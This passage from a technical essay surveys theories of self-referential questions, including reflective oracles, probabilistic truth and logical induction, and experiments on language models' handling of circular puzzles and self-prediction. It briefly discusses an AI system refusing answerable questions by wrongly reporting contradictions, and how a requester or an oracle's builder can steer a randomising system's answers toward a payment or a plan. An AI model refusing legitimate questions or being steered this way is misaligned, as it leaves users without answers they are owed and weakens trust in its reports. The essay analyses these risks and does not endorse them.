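The layers restrict only the special notation for released predictions, so the ordinary statements in the bottom layer can still describe the system. One example is "The last probability the system releases today will be below 50%." In the morning, this is usually a harmless statement about a later forecast. But if nobody asks the system anything else that day, the statement is about the system's answer to it, and is true if that answer is below 50% and false otherwise.

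Nothing in the wording would place this statement in a higher layer, so accidental circularity can return, as Kripke described with Nixon and Jones. This is an inference from the definitions of Bengio and colleagues, who do not make the point themselves.

The released number is an ordinary fact, so the result is not a contradiction. If the system has information that this is the day's last question, the Scaffold finds no self-consistent number and releases 50%, which makes the statement false. But this works only if the Predictor identifies "the last probability the system releases today" as the one it is now estimating. Otherwise, it might report 30% on the basis of past forecasts, and the statement would then be certainly true. If the statement has "at least" instead of "below", 0 and 1 are both self-consistent, and the Scaffold has to choose between them without a factual basis.

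Mathematical statements raise a harder problem. Bengio and colleagues include statements about the ideal probabilities that the Predictor tries to approximate, such as "The probability of y given x is below b." They treat these as mathematical claims whose truth the data determine, and state no layer limit for them. By the diagonal lemma, a rich enough language would contain a statement s equivalent to "The probability of s is below one half." If the data determined that s is true, its probability would be 1, so s would be false. If they determined that s is false, its probability would be 0, so s would be true. The designers would therefore have to exclude s from the language or accept that the data do not determine its truth. This argument is also an inference from their definitions.

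### What each design gives up

Three of the reaction functions from the previous section show how far the designs differ. The table gives each announced forecast, with the resulting probability in brackets. The figures are for the case where an erasure has the same effect as silence and the Guardrail does not intervene. The last column shows the narrowing method, which is the closest to the grounded default.

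| Reaction function | Probability if nobody reads a forecast | Counterfactual oracle | Lowest expected squared error | Scientist AI Scaffold | Narrowing from [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.6 | 0.6 (0.5) | 0 (0.2) | 0.4 (0.4) | 0.4 |
| 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 (1) | 0.5 (0) | 0.5 (0) | [0, 1] |
| p | 0.3 | 0.3 (0.3) | 0 or 1 (the same) | depends on the criteria | [0, 1] |

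The counterfactual oracle loses relevance. In the second row, it reports a probability of 0.3 for an event that its report makes certain. The layered language is less expressive because it excludes loops that outside facts could settle, and other loops can still enter through ordinary language. The Scaffold keeps its forecasts relevant by accounting for readers' reactions, but whoever writes the criteria still has to make a choice, which in the third row determines how likely the event is.

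The grounded default avoids all three drawbacks, but it gives the reader no information in the last two rows. A system that follows it could still add the counterfactual figure, labeled as such: "If nobody had read a forecast, the chance would have been 30%." That statement is grounded because its truth does not depend on what the system announces.

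## Answering self-referential questions at random

Researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies idealised mathematical models of reasoning machines, have developed an alternative to declining, in which the system answers every question but may answer some at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) worked this out in *Reflective Oracles* for computer programs that predict one another. If program A runs program B to predict it, and B runs A to predict A, neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* therefore lets all programs put questions to one oracle, which here means an idealised device, not an AI system.

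### What a reflective oracle may answer

A question to the oracle names a program M and a threshold p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and query the oracle itself, but it must eventually stop and output 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it follows three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers no.
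- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer and may choose at random.

The oracle makes a fresh choice each time, so it may answer the same question differently on two occasions.

Strictly speaking, "no" is the correct answer when the probability is exactly p. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this problem by reading "yes" as "at least p" and "no" as "at most p", so both answers are true in that case.

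### The liar program

Let L be a program that asks the oracle whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5. L outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if the oracle answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x is above 0.5, L outputs 1 with probability below 0.5. The oracle must then always answer no, which makes x equal to 0, a contradiction.
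- If x is below 0.5, L outputs 1 with probability above 0.5. The oracle must then always answer yes, which makes x equal to 1, also a contradiction.
- If x is 0.5, L outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows the oracle to toss a coin.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with a fair coin. Other thresholds need a biased coin. If the threshold is 0.8, the oracle has to answer yes 20% of the time, and L outputs 1 the other 80% of the time.

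This works because the question is about a probability. It would not work for "Will you answer no to this question?", which is about one particular reply. A system that tosses a coin to answer that question will be wrong whether it says yes or no.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle has to follow its rules for all programs at once. To show that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues start by guessing the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question and the probability that each program outputs 1. They then define which guesses are acceptable revisions of this one. The revised answers must follow the three rules, given the guessed outputs. The revised probability for each program must match what the original guess implies after one step of computation. For example, if the program's next step is a coin toss, its revised probability is the average of the guessed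 probabilities for the two ways it could continue. A guess that is an acceptable revision of itself describes a reflective oracle.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some guess is an acceptable revision of itself. The theorem applies to rules that assign each point a set of points, and it gives conditions under which some point belongs to its own set. Here the points are guesses, and the set assigned to each guess contains its acceptable revisions. The space of points must be compact, which roughly means closed and bounded, and convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Each assigned set must be non-empty and convex. If a sequence of guesses approaches a limit and their acceptable revisions also approach a limit, the second limit must be an acceptable revision of the first.

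The proof depends on the third rule. Without it, the oracle's answer would jump from no to yes as M's probability passed p. A forecast may have no self-consistent value when the event's probability jumps in this way. The third rule fills this gap by allowing every mixture of yes and no at p.

Unlike Kripke's construction, Kakutani's theorem does not require a monotone step, but it shows only that at least one fixed point exists and does not single one out.

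### Games between programs

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other correctly and play to win, because whichever was going to lose would change its choice.

Fallenstein and colleagues construct players that use the oracle. Suppose a player has two actions, 0 and 1, with utilities u(0) and u(1) between 0 and 1. The player asks the oracle whether a certain program outputs 1 with probability above 0.5. The program outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, which on average is above 0.5 exactly when action 1 is better. The player takes action 1 if the oracle answers yes and action 0 if it answers no.

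The players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules for these questions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. In matching pennies, the oracle has to toss a fair coin for each player, because the game has no other equilibrium.

### A program that copies the answer

Randomising does not settle questions that resemble the truth-teller. Let C be a program that asks the oracle whether C outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5 and then copies the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the oracle always answers yes, C always outputs 1, so yes is correct. Always answering no is also correct, and so is answering by flipping a fair coin. Each of these choices belongs to some reflective oracle, because Fallenstein and colleagues proved that we can fix the answers to some questions and still answer all the others by the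 rules.

Reflective oracles distinguish the liar program, which has one possible probability, from the copying program, which has three. Kripke's least fixed point treats the two alike.

The choice of reflective oracle can affect how well agents do. Suppose two agents each choose plan A or plan B. Each receives 1 if both choose A, 0.5 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. This game has three Nash equilibria, and Fallenstein and colleagues' theorems provide a reflective oracle for each. Under one oracle both agents choose A, and under another both choose B. The third oracle randomises, so each agent chooses A with probability one-third and receives one-third on average, which is less than under either of the other two.

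### Computing a reflective oracle

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. This means a program can produce, for each of the oracle's probabilities, a series of estimates that converge to the right value, although we may never know when they are close enough.

Their algorithm lists all possible questions. At stage k, it considers only the first k questions, rounds the probabilities to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs each program for k steps. It rejects any set of answers that already breaks a rule. It then tries to extend the remaining sets to the next stage and backtracks when it reaches a dead end.

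No program can compute a reflective oracle outright. If one could, a program T could estimate the probability that the oracle answers yes when asked whether T outputs 1 with probability above 0.5. T would output 0 if the estimate was above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. T never randomises, so its output is certain and the oracle has to give a definite answer. An estimate within one-third of the true probability would be enough for T to identify that answer and make it wrong, which is a contradiction. The liar program L can't do this because a query returns only one random answer, not the probability of a yes.

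A working system would have the same problem if its coin were predictable. Computers usually get random numbers from a deterministic generator. A program that had the generator's starting value could compute the system's answer in advance and do the opposite.

### Agents that model one another

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses reflective oracles to solve a long-standing problem about learning in games. A Bayesian player can learn to predict her opponents if her initial beliefs give some probability to the strategies they use. But the best strategy against a wide range of opponents is usually more complex than any strategy in that range, so players who all reason this way tend to use strategies to which their opponents gave no probability.

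A program with access to a reflective oracle can compute a best response to its beliefs about other programs that use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such players approach a Nash equilibrium when they repeat a known game indefinitely. They describe the oracle as selecting a "commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about one another, so the players don't have to agree on an equilibrium beforehand.

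Their oracle also answers questions about programs that might never stop. If a program has a 30% chance of outputting 1, a 50% chance of outputting 0 and a 20% chance of running forever, the oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. It has to use that number consistently, but no fact about the program supports one choice over another.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. In one example, the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, its own choice is evidence about the copy's, so an agent that takes this evidence into account cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove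 that their agents converge to behaviour that is approximately best given the agents' beliefs about the world, including themselves. This behaviour differs from the Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both copies would defect.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies the oracle to an idealised prediction method that averages over hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Without the oracle, the best predictor is harder to compute than the hypotheses it is supposed to cover. The oracle brings the predictor into its own class of hypotheses, so other hypotheses in the class can refer to its forecasts.

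The reflective predictor fixes a weakness in the ordinary predictor. Suppose every second digit in a binary sequence repeats the one before it, and the other digits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane used the ordinary predictor's own forecasts to choose those other digits so that it never fully learned the rule. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor always learns it.

### A language that states its own probabilities

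In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used Kakutani's theorem to find what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called a loophole in Tarski's theorem. They object, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), that languages with truth gaps cannot express which sentences are undefined, and that many useful self-referential sentences become undefined along with the paradoxes. They give each sentence a probability instead.

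Their language contains a symbol P for its own probability function. The probabilities must be coherent, which means that they come from weighting the possible interpretations of the language and adding up the weights of those in which a sentence is true. For all rational numbers a and b, they must also satisfy a reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So if a sentence has probability 0.7, the language is certain that its probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71.

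Let G be the sentence "The probability of G is below 0.3." If P(G) were below 0.3, the language would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is what G states, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.3, the language would assign probability 1 to that instead, so P(G) would be 0. Both results contradict their assumptions, so P(G) must be 0.3. This value causes no contradiction because the principle requires only that, for any positive margin, the language assign probability 1 to P(G) being within that margin of 0.3. G is true in the interpretations where P(G) is very slightly below 0.3, and these have a total weight of 30%.

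If the language also assigned probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is exactly 0.3, it would assign G probability 0, and the contradiction would return. So it can't always assign probability 1 to correct statements of its own exact probabilities. Assigning probability 1 to the general claim that it satisfies the reflection principle also leads to a contradiction. The proof doesn't give a method for calculating the probabilities.

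The truth-teller "This sentence has a probability above 0.5" can still have a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, qmaurmann (2014) looked for a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem to address such sentences. The original theorem implies that "This sentence is provable" is provable, which settles the provability version of the truth-teller. The reflection principle alone does not settle the probability version, because it permits all three values.

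### Paradoxical sentences as bets

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. The probabilities can be computed, but the algorithm is far too slow to use. They act as prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The algorithm sets the prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

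In one example, each day has its own sentence that reads "Today's price for this sentence is below 80 cents." If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. If it is 90 cents, the sentence is false and they should sell. The paper proves that the price approaches 80 cents over the days, and eventually gets so close that efficient traders can't tell which side it is on.

Each sentence is still either true or false, and anyone who later calculates the day's price precisely enough can find out which. The price of about 80 cents represents uncertainty about a definite fact, whereas a reflective oracle's answer is actually random.

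Kusum's predictor behaves similarly. Kusum proves that its forecasts match the observed frequencies in the long run on every sequence. Suppose the next digit of a sequence is 1 exactly when the predictor gives 1 a probability below 0.5. If the forecast were below, say, 0.49 infinitely often, a 1 would follow every time, and the frequencies would not match. Forecasts above 0.51 would always be followed by a 0, so they can't occur infinitely often either, and the forecasts have to approach 0.5.

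These guarantees hold only in the long run. *Logical Induction* notes that we could ruin all the algorithm's beliefs on the 23rd day and it would still count as a logical inductor. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the answer to any single question, which is what a user cares about.

### Probability with Kripke's and Gupta's methods

Catrin Campbell-Moore has combined probability with both of the main theories of circular truth. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* applies Kripke's construction to many possible worlds at once, with probabilities attached to the worlds. A sentence may be true in some worlds, false in others and unsettled in the rest, so some sentences have only a range of probabilities. Suppose it rains in worlds with a total probability of 0.3. "It is raining or the liar is true" is then true in those worlds and unsettled elsewhere, so its probability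 ranges from 0.3 to 1. The liar's probability ranges from 0 to 1.

Of these theories, this one is closest to the grounded default, because it reports what the facts settle and leaves the rest open. Campbell-Moore also argues for using a truth predicate to state principles about knowing one's own probabilities. Such a principle begins "If it is true that the probability is above one half", so it requires nothing when the probability is unsettled.

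In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018) instead take a sentence's probability to be the share of stages in a revision sequence at which it is true. The liar alternates between true and false, so its probability is 0.5. This also follows from one of their principles, that a sentence and the claim that it is true have the same probability. The liar is equivalent to the claim that it is not true, so its probability x must satisfy x = 1 − x.

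Such numbers are easy to misread. In Bae's puzzle of the three speakers, A's statement is true at two of the three guesses in the cycle, so the frequency with which it is true approaches two-thirds over the finite rounds. But if revision starts at the puzzle's only consistent solution, the frequency is 1. A user told "There is a two-thirds chance that A is right" would probably take it as evidence about A.

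The table compares the theories for a liar and a truth-teller, with a threshold of 0.5 where a theory needs one.

| Theory | Liar | Truth-teller |
|---|---|---|
| Kripke's least fixed point | no value | no value |
| Reflective oracles | 0.5 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Christiano's probabilistic truth | 0.5 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Campbell-Moore's Kripke-style theory | anywhere from 0 to 1 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
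| Revision frequencies | 0.5 | 0 or 1, depending on the starting guess |

### Tossing a coin compared with declining

A person who asks a yes-or-no question expects the answer to depend on the facts. If the system tosses a coin and says only "yes", she can't tell this from an ordinary yes. She could detect the coin toss by repeating the question, since a reflective oracle that is tossing a fair coin has only a 0.2% chance of giving the same answer ten times in a row, but few people would think to do so. The system could tell her that it tossed a coin, but that explanation makes the yes unnecessary. Declining to answer and explaining why is more honest.

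The case for randomising is stronger when a system has to act. In matching pennies, a grounded evaluation yields no prediction for either player, because each prediction depends on the other, but both players must still show a coin. A player that always shows heads when it has no prediction will lose every round to an opponent who knows this, while one that tosses a fair coin will break even on average against any opponent. A system can choose its move this way and still truthfully say that it has no grounded prediction.

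If an oracle always answers, programs also don't need instructions for what to do when it declines. An oracle that declines will miss some outputs that are definite. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no or declines. The oracle has to decline, so the program outputs 1, but the oracle can't report this. The question "Will you do anything other than answer yes?" raises the same difficulty. A reflective oracle avoids it by making the program's output random and reporting the probability correctly.

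Randomising protects well against some kinds of steering. Buridan's trick is to add a sentence that rules out an unwanted solution. The trick doesn't work on a reflective oracle, because we can keep all its answers about existing programs and still find suitable answers about any new ones. The coercive question about a million dollars fails too. If the system has decided not to pay, the question works like the liar program, and the oracle tosses a coin without any pressure to pay.

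But the person asking can set the odds of a yes. A liar program with a threshold of 0.01 makes the oracle answer yes 99% of the time. Under the oracle's rules, that yes means only "at least 1%", but a second program that releases a payment whenever it receives a yes would nearly always pay. If the system declined to answer, the payment would not go through.

Whoever builds the oracle has more influence, because the search that Leike and colleagues describe has to try sets of answers in some order, and a different order can lead to a different oracle. In the game with plans A and B, the builder could pick the order that leads both agents to choose a particular plan. Checking the oracle's answers against the three rules would not reveal this, because every reflective oracle satisfies them.

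## What language models do with circular questions and questions about themselves

A language model's replies to circular questions come from its training, not from a programmed method such as Kleene's tables, a revision rule or a reflective oracle, so only experiments can show how it handles them. To follow the grounded default unaided, a model would have to recognise which questions the facts settle. For questions about its own behaviour, it would also have to know the relevant facts about itself.

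### Sentences about their own wording

*I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024), an early test, used only harmless self-reference. It gave language models 200 pairs of sentences that describe their own wording. The sentences in each pair start the same way, but one ending makes the sentence true and the other makes it false. For example, "The number of words in this sentence is nine" is true, but ending it with "eight" makes it false. "Eight" is tempting because eight words come before it, but the last word also counts.

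The models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, both when choosing an ending and when judging finished sentences. Only GPT-4 did consistently better than chance, and it stayed in the 60% range, while untrained people scored between 89% and 93%.

The models also scored close to chance on control sentences that described another sentence instead of themselves. They therefore probably had trouble mainly with tasks such as counting words and finding letters, although GPT-4 seemed to do worse on the self-referential versions.

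Newer models seem to have no published scores. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2024 results in its review of such tests. Models have improved so much since then that the old scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Circular puzzles with a single solution

To find out whether circularity causes mistakes, we need pairs of problems that are alike in everything else. Researchers often test models on puzzles in which speakers accuse one another of lying, but all of those are circular, so they offer no comparison. Bae therefore wrote circular systems of four to six statements and made non-circular versions of them. One of the circular systems reads:

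- A: B is true.
- B: A is true or C is false, but not both.
- C: B is false and D is true.
- D: C is true or A is true, or both.

If A were true, B would be true, so C would be false. But B rules out A being true while C is false, so A and B are false. B can be false only if C is true, and then D is true as well. This is the only consistent assignment.

Bae made the grounded version by replacing the references that close the loops with their values in the solution. A then reads "FALSE", C reads "TRUE and TRUE", and D reads "C is true or FALSE", while B stays the same. Both versions have the same solution, but strong Kleene propagation settles the grounded version in two rounds and settles nothing in the original.

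A constraint version turns the same conditions into a list of requirements on bits, for example that bit A is 0, bit C is 0 or bit D is 1. It has the same solution, but none of the requirements is about another requirement.

The models had to label one statement in each system as true, false, underdetermined or inconsistent. "Underdetermined" means the statement is true in some solutions and false in others, and "inconsistent" means the system has no solution. Bae's main comparison uses 56 systems with exactly one solution, so "inconsistent" is always wrong for them. He calls a wrong answer of "inconsistent" a phantom paradox.

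He tested four open models, which anyone can download and run. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Model | "Inconsistent": circular | "Inconsistent": grounded | "Inconsistent": constraint | Correct: circular | Correct: grounded | Correct: constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% | 71% | 13% |
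| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% | 38% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% | 98% | 30% |
| Average | 45% | 14% | 9% | 32% | 72% | 18% |

On average, the models gave the wrong verdict "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for circular systems than for grounded ones (95% confidence interval 25.9 to 36.2). The difference from the constraint versions was 36.4 points. The effect was 57 points for Gemma but only about 12 for Qwen and for Llama-3.2-11B. It was not statistically significant for Llama-3.2-11B, because that model often called the grounded systems inconsistent too.

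### Difficulty, unusual wording and chance

Difficulty alone does not make a model report a contradiction. The circular systems may be harder than the grounded ones, but the constraint versions were harder still, with only 18% correct, and the models rarely called them inconsistent. Their most common mistake on the constraint versions was to answer "underdetermined".

Language models also tend to do worse on unusual text, so Bae measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each problem. Every model assigned a higher probability per word to the circular systems than to their grounded versions, the opposite of what we would expect if unusual text explained the gap. When he paired circular systems with grounded ones to which the same model assigned about the same probability, the gap was 37.1 points.

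The comparison behind this last figure largely repeats the main one on fewer problems, because the best match was the original grounded version in 159 of the 171 pairings. The figure is therefore not independent confirmation. For Qwen, only 12 of the 56 systems had a match.

The word "true" does not explain the result either. Bae also wrote a version of each system in which registers are on or off instead of statements being true or false. The gap between circular and grounded systems was 32.1 points with registers and 29.9 with statements. The models therefore seem to react to circular dependence between items.

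Bae first ran the problems through the models in batches. When he reran 256 of them one at a time, only 175 got the same label, but the gap across all 256 hardly changed, rising from 27.3 to 30.5 points. The average is therefore much more reliable than any one label.

### Circular or ungrounded?

All 56 circular systems are ungrounded, and none of their grounded versions is circular, so we can't tell from the main experiment whether circularity or ungroundedness matters. To separate the two, Bae wrote a smaller set of self-referential sentences in ordinary English.

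One of the ungrounded sentences is "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false." It can't be true, because it would then also be false, but it can consistently be false. Strong Kleene evaluation doesn't assign it this value, because both halves stay unknown. By contrast, "This very sentence is true, and 2 + 2 = 5" is grounded, because its second half is false, which makes the whole sentence false whatever the value of the first half.

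The models wrongly answered "inconsistent" 23.4 points more often for the ungrounded sentences. The pattern was clearest in Qwen, which correctly called every liar sentence inconsistent and every truth-teller underdetermined, and answered every grounded sentence correctly. But it called all eight ungrounded "both are the case" sentences inconsistent.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because those eight sentences are contradictory as well as ungrounded, and a model could be reacting to the contradiction. For ungrounded sentences whose only consistent value is true, the gap was just 9.4 points, and all of it came from Llama-3.2-11B. The set also has only 16 groups of wordings, which are variations on a few logical forms.

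In 15 of the 56 circular systems, repeated revision reaches the solution from every starting guess, although none of the 15 is grounded. If the models did something like revision, they should have handled these 15 much better than the other 41. The models called the 15 inconsistent only slightly less often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, did so 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the other 41 and 8% for the grounded versions. The models' verdicts thus seem to follow groundedness more closely than convergence under revision, though Bae made this comparison only after seeing the results.

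### How close this comes to the grounded default

A program that computed the least fixed point would solve every grounded version and leave every circular one unknown. Under Bae's scoring, it would get 100% on the grounded versions and 0% on the circular ones, because his four labels don't include "not settled by the facts". The models also treat the two versions differently, so their behavior partly matches the least-fixed-point default.

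They report "No consistent assignment exists," which is false of all 56 circular systems. "The facts do not settle this" would be true of every one. A chatbot that gave the first reason for declining to answer would be making a false statement, which the default is supposed to prevent.

A verdict of "inconsistent" is also weak evidence that a system has no solution. Bae's full set includes 36 circular systems with no solution, and the models called these inconsistent 64% of the time. But they also called the 108 solvable circular systems inconsistent in 43% of answers. Because there are three times as many solvable systems, about two in three verdicts of "inconsistent" were wrong.

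The models also answered only 72% of the grounded systems correctly, although propagation solves all of them almost instantly. Llama-3.2-11B reported a contradiction in 44% of these systems. An AI system that declined to answer whenever that model reported a contradiction would refuse a large share of answerable questions.

### Reading the answer inside the network

Bae also examined whether the models had worked out the answer by the end of the question, before they wrote anything. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every piece of text. Bae took 64 true and 64 false simple arithmetic statements and averaged the lists for each group at every layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that tends to separate true statements from false ones. He used only the layers where this direction worked well on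 arithmetic statements he had left out of the averages.

He then applied it to the puzzles. If the direction carries the answer, a puzzle whose correct answer is "true" should usually score higher than one whose correct answer is "false". It did so in 69% to 85% of such pairs for the grounded systems, depending on the model, but in only 44% to 51% for the circular ones, which is no better than chance.

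A readout like this can't serve as a test for groundedness, because the direction also didn't recover the answers to the constraint versions, with figures between 52% and 60%. A missing signal may mean that a question is ungrounded, that it is hard, or that the network represents the answer in some other way.

Bae had predicted that these versions would look like the grounded ones inside the network, but the constraint result contradicted this. He also expected circular questions to cause larger changes in the later layers and to spread the model's attention over more of the text. Instead, the later layers showed no overall difference, and attention was very slightly more concentrated.

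He also trained a classifier to tell a circular system from its grounded version using a model's internal numbers. It was almost perfect on the model it was trained on. When he trained it on three models and tested it on the fourth, it picked correctly in 96% of pairs for Llama-3.3-70B and 88% for Qwen, but only 38% for Llama-3.2-11B and 13% for Gemma. The classifier's most useful cues pointed in opposite directions in different models, so a developer could not reuse such a detector on another model.

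### "Paradox" too often, "neither" too rarely

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, found that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was similarly ready to label statements as paradoxical. He asked it to label 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. They included the liar sentence, statements about square circles and the barber who shaves exactly those who don't shave themselves, and ordinary statements on the same topics.

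The model labelled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxical, including 31 of the 32 paradoxes, half of the plain contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. A test made up only of paradoxes would have hidden these errors and given the model a score of 97%. Bae therefore recommends that tests of paradox recognition include circular systems that have solutions.

Lee's model carried more information than its answers showed. A classifier that read the network's internal numbers separated coherent from incoherent statements with 79% accuracy, averaged over the two groups, while the model's own answers reached 67%. However, he wrote all the coherent statements as controls to contrast with the others, so the classifier may have picked up some other difference between them.

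Models make the opposite mistake when the label is "neither". *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) examines sentences about groups. Suppose five patients took a drug and three improved. Neither "The patients improved" nor "The patients didn't improve" is true, because some improved and some did not. Many linguists say that both sentences fall into a gap between true and false, and adults often judge them that way.

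Nakshbandi and colleagues gave seven open models 100 such situations, with "true", "false" and "neither" as the possible answers. On average, the models chose "neither" for both sentences in only 5% of the situations, and they labeled the negative sentence false 84% of the time. They almost never made a mistake with "All the patients improved" or "Not all the patients improved", so they had interpreted the situation correctly. Their mistake was treating "not true" as "false".

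Kripke's construction requires distinguishing these. The gap here is unrelated to circularity, and linguists disagree about its source, so a model could fail this test and still handle the liar sentence well. The experiment is better evidence about the effect of instructions. A developer might hope to get the grounded default by describing it in the prompt, and Nakshbandi and colleagues tried something comparable.

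| Prompt | "Neither" for both sentences | "False" for both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 5% | 38% |
| Rule about gaps stated | 11% | 53% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1% | 55% |

Stating the rule raised Yi-1.5-9B from 1% to 56% in the first column, but the average for the other six models fell from about 5% to 3%. Llama-3.1-8B called both sentences false in 99% of the situations after reading the rule, up from 54%. Reasoning step by step made the results worse because the models restated "the patients" as "all the patients" and then refuted that version. A fourth prompt, which had the models go through the group member by member, raised the average to 14% but caused new mistakes on easy sentences.

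Both this study and Bae's tested Gemma-2-9B. It identified the gap more often than any other model with plain instructions, though in only 15% of the situations, and it also reported the most phantom paradoxes. Whether a model gives a non-classical answer therefore seems to depend more on the type of sentence and the available labels than on a general ability to detect when a value is missing.

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) get around the label problem by asking a model two separate questions: whether it can verify a claim, and whether it can refute it. If it can do neither, the claim has no truth value, and the model never has to choose the word "neither". The two answers correspond to Kripke's pair of sets, one for truths and one for falsehoods.

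In one example, a model could neither verify nor refute that the discovery of America took place in 1492, because views differ on who discovered it. On two sets of factual questions, the method raised a standard accuracy score by about six points but left inconsistent and uncertain cases unanswered. When a model can neither verify nor refute a claim, however, that result doesn't show whether the model lacks a fact or the claim is circular.

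### Larger models

These experiments used models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, most of them released well before 2026. There seems to be no published test of the leading closed models on circular systems with known solutions. *Is the Ladder Measurable?* (2026) tested six families of frontier models on 110 statements, but its purpose was to test a scale for grading contradictions. It also shows that small samples can be unreliable, since every headline number from its eight-statement pilot changed with the larger set.

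Bae's results suggest that stronger models might do better. Qwen was the most accurate model on all three kinds of problem and reported far fewer phantom paradoxes than the others. But Llama-3.3-70B, by far the largest model, reported many, so size alone is not enough. A system that can write and run code could also avoid the difficulty, because six statements have only 64 true-false combinations to check.

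That would solve a puzzle that is presented as a puzzle. Bae's prompt defines each label and includes an instruction to consider all assignments. A user who asks at the end of a long conversation whether any of the answers was wrong, including the answer to this question, provides neither. The system first has to notice that the question may be circular, and no published experiment seems to measure how often models do.

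### Recognising a paradox and avoiding one

Knowing about a paradox is also different from acting on it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Asserting the first half implies that the speaker believes it, which the second half denies. The problem comes from asserting the sentence, as it does with "I am not speaking now".

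In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on sentences of this kind in various contexts. The models mostly recognised that something was wrong, and not just by matching a memorised sentence. But their written reasoning suggested that they recalled facts about Moore's paradox and applied rules from them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned something about sentences rather than a requirement that speakers must meet.

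If that carries over to circular questions, a model might correctly explain why a truthful speaker can't answer "Will you answer no to this question?" and then answer it anyway. This is a conjecture, since the experiment didn't include such questions. Because of this possibility, a test of the grounded default should ask the model the question directly instead of asking it to classify the question.

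### Predicting one's own words

Many questions about an AI system are not circular. For example, the true answer to "How often do you drop a correct answer when a user objects?" depends on what the system does in other conversations, not on what it says in this one. The question is therefore grounded, whether or not the system knows the answer.

The circular question "What is the first word of your reply to this question?" resembles a truth-teller question, since any one-word reply is correct. Researchers can turn it into a question they can score by asking instead for the first word of the reply the model would give to some other question. They can then ask the model that other question separately and compare the first word of its reply with the prediction.

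*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents four tasks built this way. In the first three, the model has to answer immediately, without written reasoning, so that it can't write out the full reply and read the answer from it.

| Task | What the model has to do | Scores of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | name a particular early word of its own reply to a question | 38–60% |
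| Moral dilemmas | predict how probable it would consider each of two actions after reasoning at length | 54–70% |
| Prompt recognition | tell which of several similar questions led to a text it wrote | 36–61% |
| Clues | write clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a word | 91–99% |

Almost every model does well on the clues, so that task does little to distinguish them. For prompt recognition, the task description mentions five candidate questions but the sample prompt lists three, so chance is either 20% or 33%. The weakest score is barely above 33%. No model was best at every task, so skill at one is weak evidence of skill at the others.

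Naphade and colleagues then had the models predict one another's behaviour. On average, a model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did. The researchers calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. They conclude that models have privileged access to their own behaviour, meaning information about it that an outsider lacks.

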